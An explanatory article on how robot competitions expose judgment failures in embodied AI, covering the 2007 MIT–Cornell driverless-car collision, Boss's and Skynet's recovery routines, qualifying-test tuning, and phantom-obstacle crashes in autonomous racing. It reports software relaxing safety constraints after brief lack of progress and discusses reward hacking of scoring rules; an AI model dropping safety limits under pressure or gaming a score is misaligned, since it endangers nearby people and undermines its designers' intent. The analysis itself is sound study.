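# What public robot competitions reveal about failures of judgment in embodied AI

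## What robot competitions test and what counts as a failure of judgment

In November 2007 a driverless car from MIT turned across the front of another driverless car and the two collided. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) attributes the collision to the MIT car's software, which had classed the other car as a stationary object. Both cars were in a robot competition, a public event at which teams run their machines under common rules on a course, pitch or mock disaster site that someone else has laid out. These competitions let outsiders watch embodied AI (software that perceives and acts in the physical world, or a simulation of it, through a robot or vehicle) in conditions that its builders do not control. Teams sometimes also publish what their software recorded, which lets readers trace a bad decision to its source.

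Many failures at robot competitions, such as motors overheating, radio links dropping, or operators pressing the wrong key, involve no bad decision by the software. Telling them apart from failures of judgment requires a few definitions and some understanding of how a robot gets from sensing to moving.

### The competitions and their organisers

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held its first Grand Challenge on 13 March 2004, on a desert route from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. DARPA's *Grand Challenge* says the aim was to speed up the development of driverless vehicles for military use. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) reports that Congress had asked for a third of the military's ground vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, and that DARPA chose a cash prize over ordinary research contracts, with Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight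 across the Atlantic as one of its models. Nobody won the $1 million prize, and the best vehicle covered 7.4 miles of the 142-mile course. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a second desert race.

The Urban Challenge of 2007 moved the contest to the streets of a disused air base, where the cars had to merge, park and take turns at junctions alongside human drivers and other driverless cars. Eighty-nine teams registered, eleven reached the final and six finished. Urmson and colleagues, whose car Boss won, describe the event as fundamentally a software test, since most car makers can already build a vehicle that survives 60 miles of town driving. This makes the event unusually useful for studying errors of judgment.

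DARPA's later challenges turned to rescue work. DARPA (2015) described the Robotics Challenge as a response to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, which had shown the need for robots that could enter places too dangerous for people. The finals took place in Pomona, California, in June 2015. In the Subterranean Challenge, robots searched tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves for backpacks, phones and trapped survivors (DARPA, *Subterranean Challenge*). The most recent contest is about triage, the rapid sorting of casualties by who needs care first. DARPA's *Triage Challenge* lists RoboScout as winner of the $1.5 million grand prize for autonomous platforms in 2026.

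RoboCup is older, dating from 1997, and comes from academic research. Besides soccer, it now runs leagues for rescue, household and industrial robots. RoboCup's *Objective* sets out the founding goal of having a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots beat the reigning World Cup winners under the official rules by the middle of the century. The founders wanted a successor to chess as a standard problem on which researchers could compare methods. Unlike a chess program, which has complete information and waits its turn, a soccer robot has to act in real time on partial and noisy sensor readings.

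Several organisers run driverless races, including the Indy Autonomous Challenge in the United States and the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League. Both give teams race cars of the same build, so most of the difference between entrants comes from their code.

The World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing are the newest and by far the largest of these events. The city government, the state broadcaster China Media Group, the World Robot Cooperation Organization and RoboCup Asia-Pacific (2025) jointly hosted the first edition in August 2025, which drew 280 teams and more than 500 robots. A year later, the Games drew 666 teams, all but 25 of them Chinese, and 2,056 robots, according to Xinhua's *Robot participation quadruples at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026). A Beijing official quoted by the State Council of China called the first Games an "extreme test" of the technology. The Games also have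 an openly commercial purpose, and Jiang Guangzhi, head of the city's economy and information technology bureau, hopes that teams will "turn medals into orders". Entrants looking for customers probably have less reason than academics to publish a careful account of their robots' failures.

### From sensing to movement

Boss, a converted Chevrolet Tahoe, had a fairly typical design for its time. Seventeen sensors (lidar, which measures distance with laser light, plus radar and satellite positioning) fed a perception program. It combined their readings into a world model, a running estimate of where the car was, where the road ran, what was stationary, and where other vehicles were and would be over the next few seconds. A mission planner computed the fastest route to the next checkpoint, and a behavioural executive turned that route into an immediate goal, such as following a lane or waiting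 at a stop line. The motion planner generated possible trajectories towards that goal and compared them on smoothness and on distance from obstacles and the lane centre. Electric motors worked the steering column and brake pedal to follow the best one.

In this chain, the software makes judgments when it builds the world model. A parked car and a car waiting at a junction both have a speed of zero, but Urmson and colleagues wanted Boss to treat the waiting car as a dynamic obstacle because it was about to move. They call the distinction "an interpretation of the current state of the world". A vehicle gained the status "observed moving" only after its measured speed had stayed above a noise threshold for a set time, and lost it only after its speed had stayed below that threshold for a long time. The programmers fixed those thresholds before the race, and each one was a guess about what other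 drivers would do.

It enters again when the software ranks its goals. Cornell's entry in the same race, a car named Skynet, smoothed its path by minimising a cost, which Fletcher and colleagues give in full:

$$J = \alpha_c\sum c_i^2 + \alpha_d\sum (c_{i+1}-c_i)^2 + \alpha_w\sum (w_i-w_i^t)^2 + \alpha_q\sum (q_i^l+q_i^r) + \alpha_a\sum a_i^2 - \alpha_v\sum v_i$$

For each point *i* along the path, *c* is the curvature, *w* the sideways shift from a rough first path (with *wᵗ* its target value), *a* the forward acceleration and *v* the speed. The two *q* terms measure how far the path cuts into the spacing the designers wanted on the left and right. The α's are weights. Speed carries a minus sign, so going faster lowers the sum, and a path that passes an obstacle a little too closely can still have the lowest sum if it is fast enough. The engineers ranked the car's goals by deciding which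 to put in the sum and which to make rigid constraints. No gain in speed could override the six constraints, which included a minimum distance from every obstacle, the car's turning limit and the edge of the permitted driving area.

People wrote all of this by hand, and most cases before 2020 concern hand-written planners. Boss's executive was a family of state machines, which are programs that switch between a fixed set of modes. It encoded the traffic rules and "how and when these rules should be violated". After a bad turn, an engineer could look up which mode the car had been in and why.

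Newer robots rely more on trained policies. A policy is the rule, often a trained neural network, that maps what a robot senses to what it does. Tien Kung Omni, a humanoid from the Beijing company X-Humanoid, won a 400-metre title at the 2026 Games with its arms held up near its face. Its engineers had designed a human arm swing, but the odd posture emerged when they trained the robot in simulation with a continuous reward, a numerical score that the training procedure tries to raise. Han Gang, a motion-control specialist at the company, told Global Times in *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) that fast arm swings overheat the shoulder joints. That explanation is plausible, but no one could have found it by reading the code. To find out why a trained policy behaves as it does, engineers have to examine the rewards and training data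 and run further experiments.

Many current machines mix both methods. According to Beijing News' *机器人如何完成一场自主奔跑？* (2026), the runners at the 2026 Games followed a planned lane and used lidar to locate themselves on a 3D map of the arena that the teams had made beforehand. In these robots, a trained gait can carry out a conventional plan correctly and still take the machine to the wrong place.

### Who was in control

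A failure can be attributed to the software only if the software was making the decision. In teleoperation, a person directly controls the robot's movements from a distance. Under supervised autonomy, the robot plans and moves by itself while a person sets targets, approves steps or corrects errors. Under full autonomy, the robot receives no human input between the start and end of a run, apart from an emergency stop. An intervention is any human act during a run that changes its course, such as a pause, reset, takeover or physical rescue.

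According to DARPA's *Innovation in Human-supervised Robotic Technology*, the Robotics Challenge promoted supervised autonomy because it lets people without expert training direct a robot even when the radio link is slow or intermittent. Other organisers let teams choose the level of autonomy. Teams in the 2026 free-fighting event could use remote control, partial autonomy or full autonomy, and an operator could wear a motion-capture suit and have the robot copy their punches, according to Beijing Daily's *世界人形机器人运动会｜机器人自由搏击高度还原真人规则* (2026).

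The organisers' label for an event does not always show whether the robots acted without human help. At the 2026 Games, the 400 metres counted as fully autonomous although an operator sent the start command after the gun, so a false start was a human error. Beijing News also reports that officials prompted operators over an intercom to stop the robots remotely once they had crossed the line. The label is still accurate, since both acts fall outside the run itself. The Urban Challenge is less clear. Nobody steered the cars, but DARPA staff could pause them by radio, and three of the six finishers needed some human intervention to complete the course, so strictly speaking those three runs were not fully autonomous.

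The competition format, meaning the rules on control, intervention, scoring, safety and disclosure, also affects what can be learned from a result. Yang (2026) reports in *机器人“全自主”奔跑！世界人形机器人运动会再升级* that the organisers of the 2026 obstacle races dropped a coefficient that had adjusted scores by control mode, to focus on whether a robot could cross rough ground. That is reasonable to measure, but a finishing time from such a race no longer indicates whether a person or the robot was choosing the steps.

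A judgment failure is a bad action that results from how the software interpreted the situation or ranked its goals, and not from a broken part or an operator's mistake. Suppose a humanoid opens a door, steps forward and falls across the threshold. If a gear in its ankle cracked as the foot took the weight, the fall is a hardware fault. If the ankle was sound but the operator, watching delayed video, ordered the step while the robot's hand was still gripping the handle, it is an operator error. The fall is a judgment failure only if every part worked, nobody touched the controls, and the robot fell because its world model represented the door as staying open when a spring was already pushing it shut.

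Real cases are harder to classify. A programming bug counts as a judgment failure if it causes the failure by corrupting the robot's picture of the scene or the order of its goals. Under supervised autonomy, the operator and the software can both be at fault, since the operator may approve a step that the software proposed based on a false picture. It is usually most useful to ask what the software represented just before the fall and whether the operator could have seen that it was wrong.

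### Three kinds of judgment failure

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Three kinds of judgment failure in robots are relevant to this problem, and they require different remedies.

A misread situation is a judgment failure in which the robot's internal picture of the scene is wrong in a way that matters. Boss made two needless U-turns in the 2007 final, adding two miles to its route, because its software represented the lane ahead as completely blocked by traffic when there was no traffic. Turning round was sensible given that picture, and the goal of reaching the next checkpoint was sound. Alignment researchers care about such cases because a system with acceptable aims can still do harm through false beliefs, and because someone who sees only its behaviour cannot easily tell a false belief from a bad aim. If the fault lies only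 in perception, retraining the system's goals will not correct it.

Unsafe recovery is an attempt to get out of trouble that creates a new danger, for example by dropping a safety constraint to keep moving. Boss's software could have made such an attempt, though no accident followed. It kept a recovery level that started at zero, rose with each failure and represented how much risk the car could accept. On an ordinary road, the car first tried goals further along its lane, then backed up for a fresh view, tried again and finally made a U-turn. The software could switch off the planner's usual bias against oncoming lanes if necessary. If the car had moved less than a metre in five minutes, a last-resort program ordered a random local movement.

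Urmson and colleagues wanted a car that "never gives up", with good reason, because a car that never relaxes a rule can wait forever behind an obstacle that does not exist. The recovery system activated 17 times in the final, and its mildest level was enough on 14 of those occasions. But lack of progress triggers the escalation whether the car is stuck because of a sensor error or because something really is in the way. The worry for alignment is that constraints may hold when they are easy to follow but give way under pressure, when people need them most.

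Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while failing at what it was meant to capture. The free-fighting rules of 2026 gave one point for a punch and three for a kick. Under that scoring alone, a robot in the lead would do best to stay out of reach for the rest of the round, which is presumably why the rules also deducted a point for prolonged passivity. RoboCup guards against reward hacking more broadly by having its committees review the rules every year, to bring the leagues closer to the real world and avoid artificial set-ups that only improve performance within a league. In a competition, the training procedure can exploit a measure by adjusting the policy, and so can the team by reading the rulebook closely.

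A surprising solution counts as reward hacking only if it raises the score without serving the score's purpose. Tien Kung Omni's gait surprised its engineers, but it was not a hack, because they wanted a fast 400 metres and got one. Alignment researchers expect gaps between score and purpose to matter more as systems get better at raising whatever score they are given.

### How far to trust the evidence

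The best evidence of why a robot failed is an analysis of its logs by the people who built it. The study by Fletcher and colleagues is a model example. Engineers from both teams wrote it together, reconstructed what each car's software had represented at each stage, and identified faults on both sides. The MIT team also put its race logs online so others could check the work.

Reports in which a team describes its own failures without releasing the data rank below that. They often contain details that only the team could know, but the team also chooses how to present them. Urmson and colleagues admit that bugs in perception and planning caused Boss's U-turns, then present the same episode as proof that the recovery system worked well. Both claims can be true, but a rival team might have stressed only the bugs.

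Official scores are harder to slant but give little information about causes. DARPA's short history of the Urban Challenge records that six vehicles crossed the finish line, but it doesn't mention that three of them had human help on the way, which the winning team's article reports.

News reports come next, and are often the only source for the Beijing Games. They are good for rules, dates and times, but on causes they mostly repeat what a developer told a reporter, as with the overheating shoulders. A well-documented failure from 2007 therefore supports firmer conclusions about the cause than a widely reported one from 2026, although it involves much older software.

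Video of a failure with no known cause ranks last as evidence, however many people have watched it, because a clip of the humanoid at the door would look much the same whether the ankle, the operator or the world model had failed.

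## The MIT–Cornell collision at the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge

MIT's car, Talos, and Cornell's car, Skynet, collided about four and a half hours into the Urban Challenge final, at a junction leading onto a one-way stretch of a loop called the Main Circuit. Both were moving at roughly walking pace, suffered only a few scrapes, and went on to finish. Every contributing factor that Fletcher and colleagues found in the two cars' logs was in the software.

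### Eleven robots and their chase drivers

The eleven finalists shared the streets of the old air base with traffic from thirty Ford Tauruses, which DARPA had fitted with safety cages and given to professional drivers. Each robot had to drive 60 miles in three timed missions, and DARPA added time penalties for dangerous or erroneous driving. Teams received the road map in advance but got their list of checkpoints only five minutes before launch, so they couldn't rehearse a route.

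A DARPA chase vehicle followed each robot. Its driver could pause the robot by radio and restart it when the road was clear. In extreme cases the driver could disable the robot, which shut off the engine and required the team to recover the car. DARPA's control centre could also stop every robot on the course at once. The chase vehicles added eleven vehicles to the traffic that the robots' software had to interpret, and one of them was stopped in front of Talos at the junction.

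### The scene from outside

Skynet reached the junction first. It stopped, pulled out about two car lengths onto the Main Circuit, stopped, backed up, stopped again, crept forward a car length and stopped once more. Talos came up behind Skynet's chase vehicle, drove round it on the left, waited beside it while Skynet reversed, and then moved up to the stop line. Skynet was still standing in the junction, so Talos pulled out to pass it on the left. Talos drew alongside and looked likely to get by, but then turned right across Skynet's path just as Skynet started forward.

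The weather was fine and visibility was good, so a human driver in either car would have had no trouble. Fletcher and colleagues concede that neither robot drove in a way that a human driver would have considered "sensible".

### Skynet's recovery from an obstacle that was not there

Skynet's difficulties began with how Cornell's software represented the lane. The software joined the map's GPS waypoints into straight-edged polygons that marked the permitted driving area. This worked on straight roads and gentle bends, but on a sharp turn the polygon could cut off a large part of the real lane. At this turn, concrete barriers on the right took up much of what remained. The planner could not produce a path outside the polygon, because the boundary was one of its rigid constraints.

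That left almost no slack. The planner recomputed its path ten times a second. If the laser readings shifted slightly from one cycle to the next, the current path could become infeasible, and Skynet would brake. These shifts were more likely near the barriers, because the car's lasers and radars produced more false detections within 1.5 metres of an object. Skynet stuttered at this corner several times during the race.

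Skynet's tracking program matched sensor readings to objects by sampling many possible assignments and keeping the more likely ones. Shortly before the collision, a wrong assignment then caused a more persistent error by placing a nonexistent obstacle in the lane, and Skynet braked hard. The program deleted this phantom after about two seconds, but the planner had already adjusted its constraints to fit it, and the adjustments lasted long enough for the software to declare the lane blocked.

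That declaration started a routine called blockage recovery. According to the log, it went like this:

1. Skynet reversed to get a better line into the turn.
2. The planner tried the turn again while ignoring small obstacles. It found a path, and Skynet moved forward until small laser errors made that path infeasible too.
3. The routine removed the lane boundaries. The planner still found no way through, because of the barriers.
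4. The designers had forbidden a second reverse at this level, to prevent an endless loop of backing up and retrying. Skynet therefore stood still and started a timer. After several minutes without progress the software would have wiped its obstacle map, and eventually restarted the planner.

Before Skynet's timer ran out, a chance variation in the laser data made the path look feasible again just as Talos pulled out to pass, and Skynet started moving.

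Elsewhere in the same article, Fletcher and colleagues describe the routine in a different order, in which the car wipes its obstacle map before relaxing any limits. The order matters because a car that clears stale data first may not need to relax anything. In the logged sequence, Skynet relaxed its limits while the errors that had stopped it were still coming in.

Two parts of Skynet's planner could have taken account of Talos, but neither did. The part that handled other vehicles did so by lane, and Talos was outside the lane polygon. Talos was also alongside Skynet, so it was ignored by the part that considered only obstructions in the path ahead. The lasers on Skynet's flanks scanned in a vertical plane, so they measured Talos's position poorly and could not measure its speed. Skynet started tracking Talos as a moving object one second before impact, when Talos came into view of the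 forward lasers. With barriers on one side and Talos on the other, Skynet had nowhere to go, and its log shows no change of speed or heading before contact.

By this time the recovery routine had removed the lane boundary as a limit on where Skynet could drive, but the same boundary still determined which other cars the planner took into account. Fletcher and colleagues do not remark on this inconsistency. If software allows a car to leave its lane, it needs to consider the vehicles outside that lane.

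This recovery was unsafe because it created a danger that the original problem had not posed. Skynet was standing behind an imaginary object that its own software was about to delete. To get moving again, it backed up towards following traffic and then stopped in the middle of a junction, where it looked parked even though its planner could start it moving at any moment without checking to the side.

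Skynet hit Talos mainly because of its stop-start movement, not because it had dropped its safety limits. Nothing suggests that Talos counted as one of the small obstacles that the routine ignored, and it is unclear whether Skynet ever used its permission to leave the lane. It is still worrying that Skynet dropped these limits after only a few seconds without progress.

Skynet's blockage recovery ran ten times in the six hours of the race, and Fletcher and colleagues connect only this run with a collision. Boss, the winning car, ran its own recovery routine 17 times without an accident. These routines are usually harmless, but that depends on no one being nearby, and in the published description of Skynet's routine, the next step does not depend on whether another car is close.

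### Talos and the 3.0 m/s threshold

MIT's software sorted everything around the car into static and moving obstacles, without trying to recognise vehicles. It classed something as moving only if the object's measured speed exceeded 3.0 metres per second, or about 11 km/h.

The engineers set the threshold that high because a moving car's sensors pick up different parts of the objects around it, and a change in the visible part of a wall looks much like motion. In one case, Talos's laser scanner detected a patch of wall through a narrow gap, and the readings were indistinguishable from those of a fast-approaching car. A low threshold would have produced many such false detections.

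The MIT team also had a reason for not identifying vehicles. Until June 2007, its software had classified them by size and position in the lane. During a DARPA visit that month, sensor noise made the software briefly lose track of a waiting car and then detect it again under a new identification number. The software treated the car as a new arrival, so Talos went ahead out of turn. The team concluded that later stages of the software relied too heavily on such labels, and removed them.

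Talos's software projected a no-go region in front of each moving obstacle, longer for faster obstacles, but made no prediction for static ones. Talos would have given way if Skynet had been going faster than the 3 m/s threshold for a moving obstacle. Skynet was going 1.5 m/s, so the software represented it as a cluster of static objects whose outline kept shifting. The software did not flag the shifting because the outlines of real static objects also change as the viewpoint moves.

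Talos had another safeguard on ordinary stretches of road, where it kept a standoff distance from obstacles in its lane. The engineers had switched this off inside junctions because they assumed an obstacle there would be a signpost, a traffic island or an overhanging tree.

Talos's motion planner grew a tree of possible trajectories, each of which had to end with the car safely stopped. As Talos entered the junction, its target point moved farther along the Main Circuit. To enter the new lane at a shallow enough angle, Talos had to pass between Skynet on its right and the lane boundary on its left, then turn right. The path ran close to Skynet and carried a high penalty, but it was physically possible as long as Skynet did not move.

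When Skynet moved, the gap narrowed and every trajectory in the tree failed. The planner fell back on its emergency plan, which combined the hardest allowed braking with the steering from the last path that had worked. That path turned right, so Talos braked while turning into Skynet. The road to the left was open, but the planner treated the lane boundary as uncrossable, even to avoid a crash. Fletcher and colleagues think the planner should have softened the boundary in an emergency and prioritized avoiding the collision.

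The two logs give this timeline for the final second:

| Time from contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −1 s | Skynet's software starts tracking Talos as a moving object |
| −550 ms | Talos's planner finds no safe path and triggers an emergency stop |
| About −500 ms | Talos gets too close for Skynet's sensors, and Skynet's software assumes it is continuing as before |
| −400 ms | DARPA pauses Talos, which is coasting |
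| 0 | Contact, with Talos at 1.5 m/s |
| +750 ms | Talos comes to rest |

Talos had been travelling at around 2 m/s and lost only about a quarter of that speed in the half second available. DARPA's pause arrived 150 milliseconds after the planner's own emergency stop, too soon for a person to have noticed the stop and responded to it. Whoever sent the pause had probably seen the collision coming before Talos's software detected the danger.

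### One bug and several design decisions

Talos should not have been beside Skynet. Shortly before the junction, two lanes merged into one. MIT's software mapped drivable ground by marking out each lane, and where two lanes ran side by side, it also marked the strip between them as drivable. At the merge it correctly stopped marking the left lane, but it kept marking the strip beside it as drivable. This made the remaining lane 3 metres too wide on the left.

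The map showed room to get past the chase vehicle, so Talos drove through the extra space without entering its overtaking mode or any recovery mode. Fletcher and colleagues write that without the bug, Talos would have had to queue.

"The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened" treats the bug as a gap in testing that holds little further interest. That seems too dismissive, because by the paper's own account the collision would not have happened without the bug. The bug also made Talos misread the situation, by giving it a false picture of the road to which it then responded reasonably. But fixing the bug would have left Talos just as likely to cut in front of a slow car somewhere else.

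The remaining factors, in their view, were "more than just bugs" and reflected hard trade-offs. The case for calling them trade-offs is strongest for perception. Both teams had to group noisy sensor readings into objects. Cornell's method settled on a best guess about which readings belonged together, and sometimes it detected objects that weren't there. MIT's method required a strong signal of motion, so it missed slow cars. Each team could have reduced its own kind of error only by accepting more of the other's.

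Fletcher and colleagues later ran a vehicle-recognition program on Talos's recorded data. It detected both Skynet and the chase vehicle, but only in a fraction of the frames, and it also falsely detected vehicles among the trees. Several teams used a partial remedy, a status like Boss's "observed moving". This might not have prevented the collision, because a car that only creeps below the speed threshold is never given that status.

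Calling the emergency plan a trade-off is less convincing. Choosing between crossing a lane boundary and colliding is not difficult when the collision is half a second away, and the article provides the better rule.

The two cars made opposite mistakes with the same constraint. Skynet's routine discarded the lane boundary because the car had been stuck for a few seconds, while Talos's planner kept to it when crossing it might have avoided the crash. Making constraints stricter in general would have helped only with Skynet, and making them looser would have helped only with Talos. Neither program had any representation of the boundary's purpose. It mostly protects a car from oncoming traffic, and this road was one-way.

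In the days after the race, nobody had yet worked out most of this. DARPA's director, Tony Tether, said that officials had not determined which team was at fault, according to MIT Technology Review's *MIT Comes in Fourth at Urban Challenge, Plays by Different Rules* (2007). John Leonard, who led the MIT team, told the magazine that Talos had taken Skynet for a stationary object and was curving back into the lane when Skynet moved forward and hit it. The logs support his account. But it describes Skynet as hitting Talos, and MIT's widened lane and emergency steering became known only through the joint analysis.

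### Tuned for the qualifying test

Both cars were trying to get into the new lane quickly, a behavior that Fletcher and colleagues trace to the qualifying event in the week before the final, and in particular to a course called Area A. There the robots had to turn through two-way traffic and merge into it on a tight loop lined with concrete barriers. A car that was slow to get fully into its lane risked meeting oncoming traffic, so teams tuned their cars to enter the lane quickly. Talos and Skynet still had this tuning in the final, although there was no oncoming traffic at the junction where they met.

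Another team's account shows how strong the pressure was. *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications* (McBride, Ivan and colleagues, 2008) reports that a team of engineers mostly from Ford, Delphi and Honeywell privately called Area A the "circles of death" and counted about a dozen cars circling in both directions.

Team CarOLO's car, Caroline, needed five attempts to pass, each described in the team's report, *Caroline* (2014). In the first, Caroline drove into the opposite lane because its software mistook the barriers narrowing the course for obstacles to overtake. The third attempt started well, but the car then waited too long to merge, and the judges paused it and demanded "more progressive behavior". The engineers changed some parameters, and on the next attempt Caroline drove briskly but failed to give way to oncoming traffic. They then moved the parameters back towards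 caution, and the car passed with about eight clean laps.

Within a few runs, officials had pushed a team to be bolder, and the team had gone too far. Neither was being foolish, since a robot that never merges is useless and the judges had to test for that. But the team then carried parameters chosen to satisfy a judge on one loop of road into the final, where the roads were different.

McBride and colleagues complain that the qualifying event demanded things that the final did not test again. They had a grievance, since DARPA disqualified their truck, the XAV-250, from the final for excessive delay, but the incident is still informative. The truck, which ran MIT's planning software, stopped at a junction because its software misclassified a bump in the road surface as a kerb. Normally the software would have waited about 90 seconds and then relaxed its rule against crossing kerbs. During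 qualifying, the engineers had made that wait roughly ten times longer after trouble at a roadblock, and they forgot to change it back. When they went to collect the disqualified truck, it had a valid path ready and was waiting for the timer to run out.

The XAV-250 kept to its constraint and was eliminated, while Skynet relaxed its constraints within seconds and finished the race despite a collision. DARPA's rules also required cars to switch to a traffic-jam mode after a long lack of progress at a junction. Teams designing recovery routines under these rules had good reason to make them relax constraints after only a short wait.

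It is harder to say how far the format explains the crash. All eleven finalists got through Area A, and most of them did not hit another vehicle. Fletcher and colleagues report no test of what either car would have done at the junction with gentler settings. The format made this sort of failure more likely, but the crash also required the two teams' particular designs and a rendering bug.

### Seven collisions and close calls

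Fletcher and colleagues list seven times during the race when robots collided or nearly did. These incidents involved the cars already introduced, as well as Ben from the University of Pennsylvania, Knight Rider from the University of Central Florida, and Odin from Team VictorTango.

| Time into race | Cars | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h | Skynet, XAV-250, Ben | Skynet overtook a queue near a junction and met first the XAV-250 and then Ben coming the other way | DARPA paused Skynet and the XAV-250, then Skynet again |
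| 1 h 30 min | Ben, Knight Rider | Ben was merging into a lane where DARPA had just paused Knight Rider | DARPA paused Ben |
| 2 h | Caroline, Talos | Caroline turned left across Talos's path | Talos began an emergency stop, and DARPA paused both |
| 3 h | Caroline, Talos | Caroline advanced on Talos, which was trying to steer round it | Collision, followed by a DARPA pause |
| 4 h | Odin, Talos | Odin stopped as it entered a junction, and then both cars set off | Talos braked and swerved, without DARPA's help |
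| 4 h 30 min | Skynet, Talos | The crash described above | Collision, despite a DARPA pause |
| 5 h 20 min | Ben, Talos | Ben stopped at a junction, Talos turned across it, and Ben set off | Ben stopped and Talos completed the turn, with no DARPA pause reported |

DARPA paused vehicles in five of the seven incidents. The pauses clearly prevented contact between Ben and Knight Rider, and probably did so in Skynet's overtaking incident too. When Caroline turned across Talos, the car's own emergency stop had already begun before the pause, so nobody can say which was decisive. The robots resolved the other two incidents on their own. The table can't show how often these cars would have crashed without supervision, because we don't know what would have happened without each pause.

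DARPA partly caused one of the near misses. Knight Rider had become separated from its chase vehicle, and officials paused it so the chase driver could catch up. They expected Ben to stay in the left lane and pass, but Ben had checked that the right lane was clear and was already moving into it.

Talos appears in five of the seven rows, and in four of them its software failed to allow for what a stopped or slow car might do next. In the incidents with Odin and Ben, the other car stopped and its predicted time of arrival went to infinity, so Talos's software let it proceed. In both the earlier collision with Caroline and the crash with Skynet, Talos kept planning new routes around a slow car that it represented as a static object. This pattern is good evidence that the crash with Skynet was not just the result of chance conditions at one junction. It is weaker evidence that Talos was worse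 than its rivals, because the list comes from the race webcast and car logs, and MIT's engineers had full access to their own car's logs.

Other records of the day are less detailed. DARPA calls the Skynet crash the "first true accident of the day", although Talos and Caroline had collided an hour and a half earlier. McBride and colleagues present the XAV-250's meeting with Skynet as intelligent behaviour by their truck, which slowed and took evasive action, but they leave out DARPA's pause. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007*, an eyewitness report of what appears to be the same jam, describes the Cornell car pulling out to pass and then freezing. From the roadside, a car that DARPA had stopped by radio looked the same as one whose software had failed.

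### What the human drivers did

The first incident in the table also shows how a robot and a human driver handled the same situation. Skynet was stopped in the oncoming lane under a DARPA pause, and Ben drove past it through the available space. Ben's chase driver, who was next, could have followed through the same space but drove up over the kerb on the far side to stay well clear of anything Skynet might do.

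Fletcher and colleagues take this to show that people avoid driving into the path of an occupied vehicle even when it is stationary. Their evidence is one driver's behaviour on one occasion, and that driver knew the other car was a robot. Still, most drivers will recognise the habit of giving a waiting car more room than a parked one because it may be about to pull out, whereas Talos's software gave both the same room.

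People settle who goes first at junctions and in car parks largely by eye contact, which the traffic drivers could not make with the robots. After the race, DARPA said that its drivers had found this unnerving and had started watching the front wheels for a sign of what a robot would do next.

Fletcher and colleagues suggest that driverless cars could broadcast their intentions to each other by radio as a substitute for eye contact. They point out that many cars would lack the equipment for years, that some would send inaccurate data, and that an enemy could jam the signal in military use. The crash suggests another difficulty, which is that a car may not know it is about to move early enough to warn others. Skynet set off when a chance flicker in its laser data opened a path, just as Talos was pulling out. Beforehand, it could have broadcast only that it was a car, that it was trying to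 go forward, and that it might start at any time, though that would probably have been enough warning for Talos.

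## Driverless racing cars that misread their situation

Talos and Skynet collided at roughly walking pace, but a racing car at 200 km/h covers nearly 30 metres in half a second, so its software has far less time to correct a misjudgment. In other ways racing is easier than town driving. Teams map the circuit beforehand, nobody is on board, and the only other traffic is a handful of similar cars going the same way. In the best-documented crashes, the software first misjudged the car's own position or a rival's, and its response to the error often made things worse.

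### The steering command that was not a number

In October 2020, a car from Acronis SIT, the team of the Schaffhausen Institute of Technology, pulled away from the start line, turned hard right and hit a concrete wall. It was competing in Roborace, a now-defunct series for driverless electric cars, and no other cars were on the track.

The team's principal told broadcasters that the cause was not immediately clear. The Next Web (2020) traced the explanation to a Reddit user who claimed to be one of the team's engineers. In the comment, quoted in The Drive's *Why that autonomous race car crashed straight into a wall*, the user wrote that the fault arose while a human driver was taking the car to the start line. The steering signal became "NaN" ("not a number"), the value a computer returns when a calculation has no valid result. The steering then locked fully to the right. When the car received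 permission to start, the accelerator worked normally.

The engineer added that the planned path was good and that the logs showed the controller trying to steer left. *Driverless Race Car Speeds Straight into Wall*, which quotes this comment, suggests that the human driver had locked the wheel, but nothing in the comment supports that. If the comment is accurate, the car perceived the track correctly and planned a good path, so the crash was caused by a software defect and not by a misread situation.

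A human driver would have felt the stuck wheel before pulling away. Software can do the equivalent by comparing the requested steering angle with the measured one and keeping the car from starting if they differ. *Minimalistic Autonomous Stack for High-Speed Time-Trial Racing* (Ali, Jardali and colleagues, 2025) describes a check of this kind in Indiana University's Indy Autonomous Challenge car. A simple limit check might not have helped Acronis SIT, because any comparison with NaN counts as false, so a rule such as "stop if the angle is above the limit" would never trigger. The team had never seen the fault in testing, according to Hackaday's *Fail Of The Week* (2020).

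Time pressure causes other errors that have little to do with judgment. In the 2021 Indianapolis final of the Indy Autonomous Challenge, the car of TII EuroRacing, an Italian-Emirati team, slowed to its cool-down speed a lap early and finished second. The engineers had changed the lap plan minutes before the run and entered the wrong lap. According to *er.autopilot 1.0* (Raji, Caporale and colleagues, 2023), the team named this the "Million dollar bug", after the first prize.

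### Two phantom cars in Las Vegas

The next event, at the Las Vegas Motor Speedway in January 2022, was a series of duels. One car, the defender, held a fixed speed on the inner line, and the attacker had to pass it within a set part of the track. The cars then swapped roles. If both had passed, they repeated the round at a higher speed, until one of them failed. The semi-final between TII EuroRacing and the Technical University of Munich (TUM) ended when one car reacted to an obstacle that did not exist, lost control and crashed. The final between TUM and PoliMOVE, from Milan, ended when a car spun for the same reason.

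In the semi-final, the defender's speed had reached 60 metres per second (216 km/h) when TII EuroRacing's radar falsely detected a stationary object ahead. The planner responded with a series of abrupt manoeuvres, each quite different from the last, and the controller could not follow them. The car's heading drifted more than 6 degrees from the planned path, compared with an error of no more than about 1 degree on fast laps at the same track. At 6 degrees, a safety check overrode the controller and braked hard. The tyres were cold, and the car spun and hit the track boundary.

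The car misread its situation because of a false detection, and its hard braking was an unsafe recovery. Raji and colleagues attribute the technical failure to the safety check. Their controller had handled similar conditions in simulation with the check off, and they concede that the effect of braking hard at that speed on cold tyres would have been trivial to foresee. They propose limiting the hard brake to low speeds and to cases where the car is not carrying out its commands.

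TUM's phantom car in the final had a more complicated cause, which Betz, Betz, Fent and colleagues (2022) describe in *TUM autonomous motorsport*. PoliMOVE's car was passing on the outside when a large number of reflections delayed TUM's lidar processing by 200 milliseconds. At 67 metres per second, the top defending speed that day, a car travels more than 13 metres in that time. The tracking program matched a new detection to a known car only if the two were within a fixed distance, and the new detection of PoliMOVE's car was too far away. The program therefore registered a second car and kept the first in memory. It kept projecting the first car's path along a curve towards the inside of the track, until the phantom was exactly where TUM's own car was.

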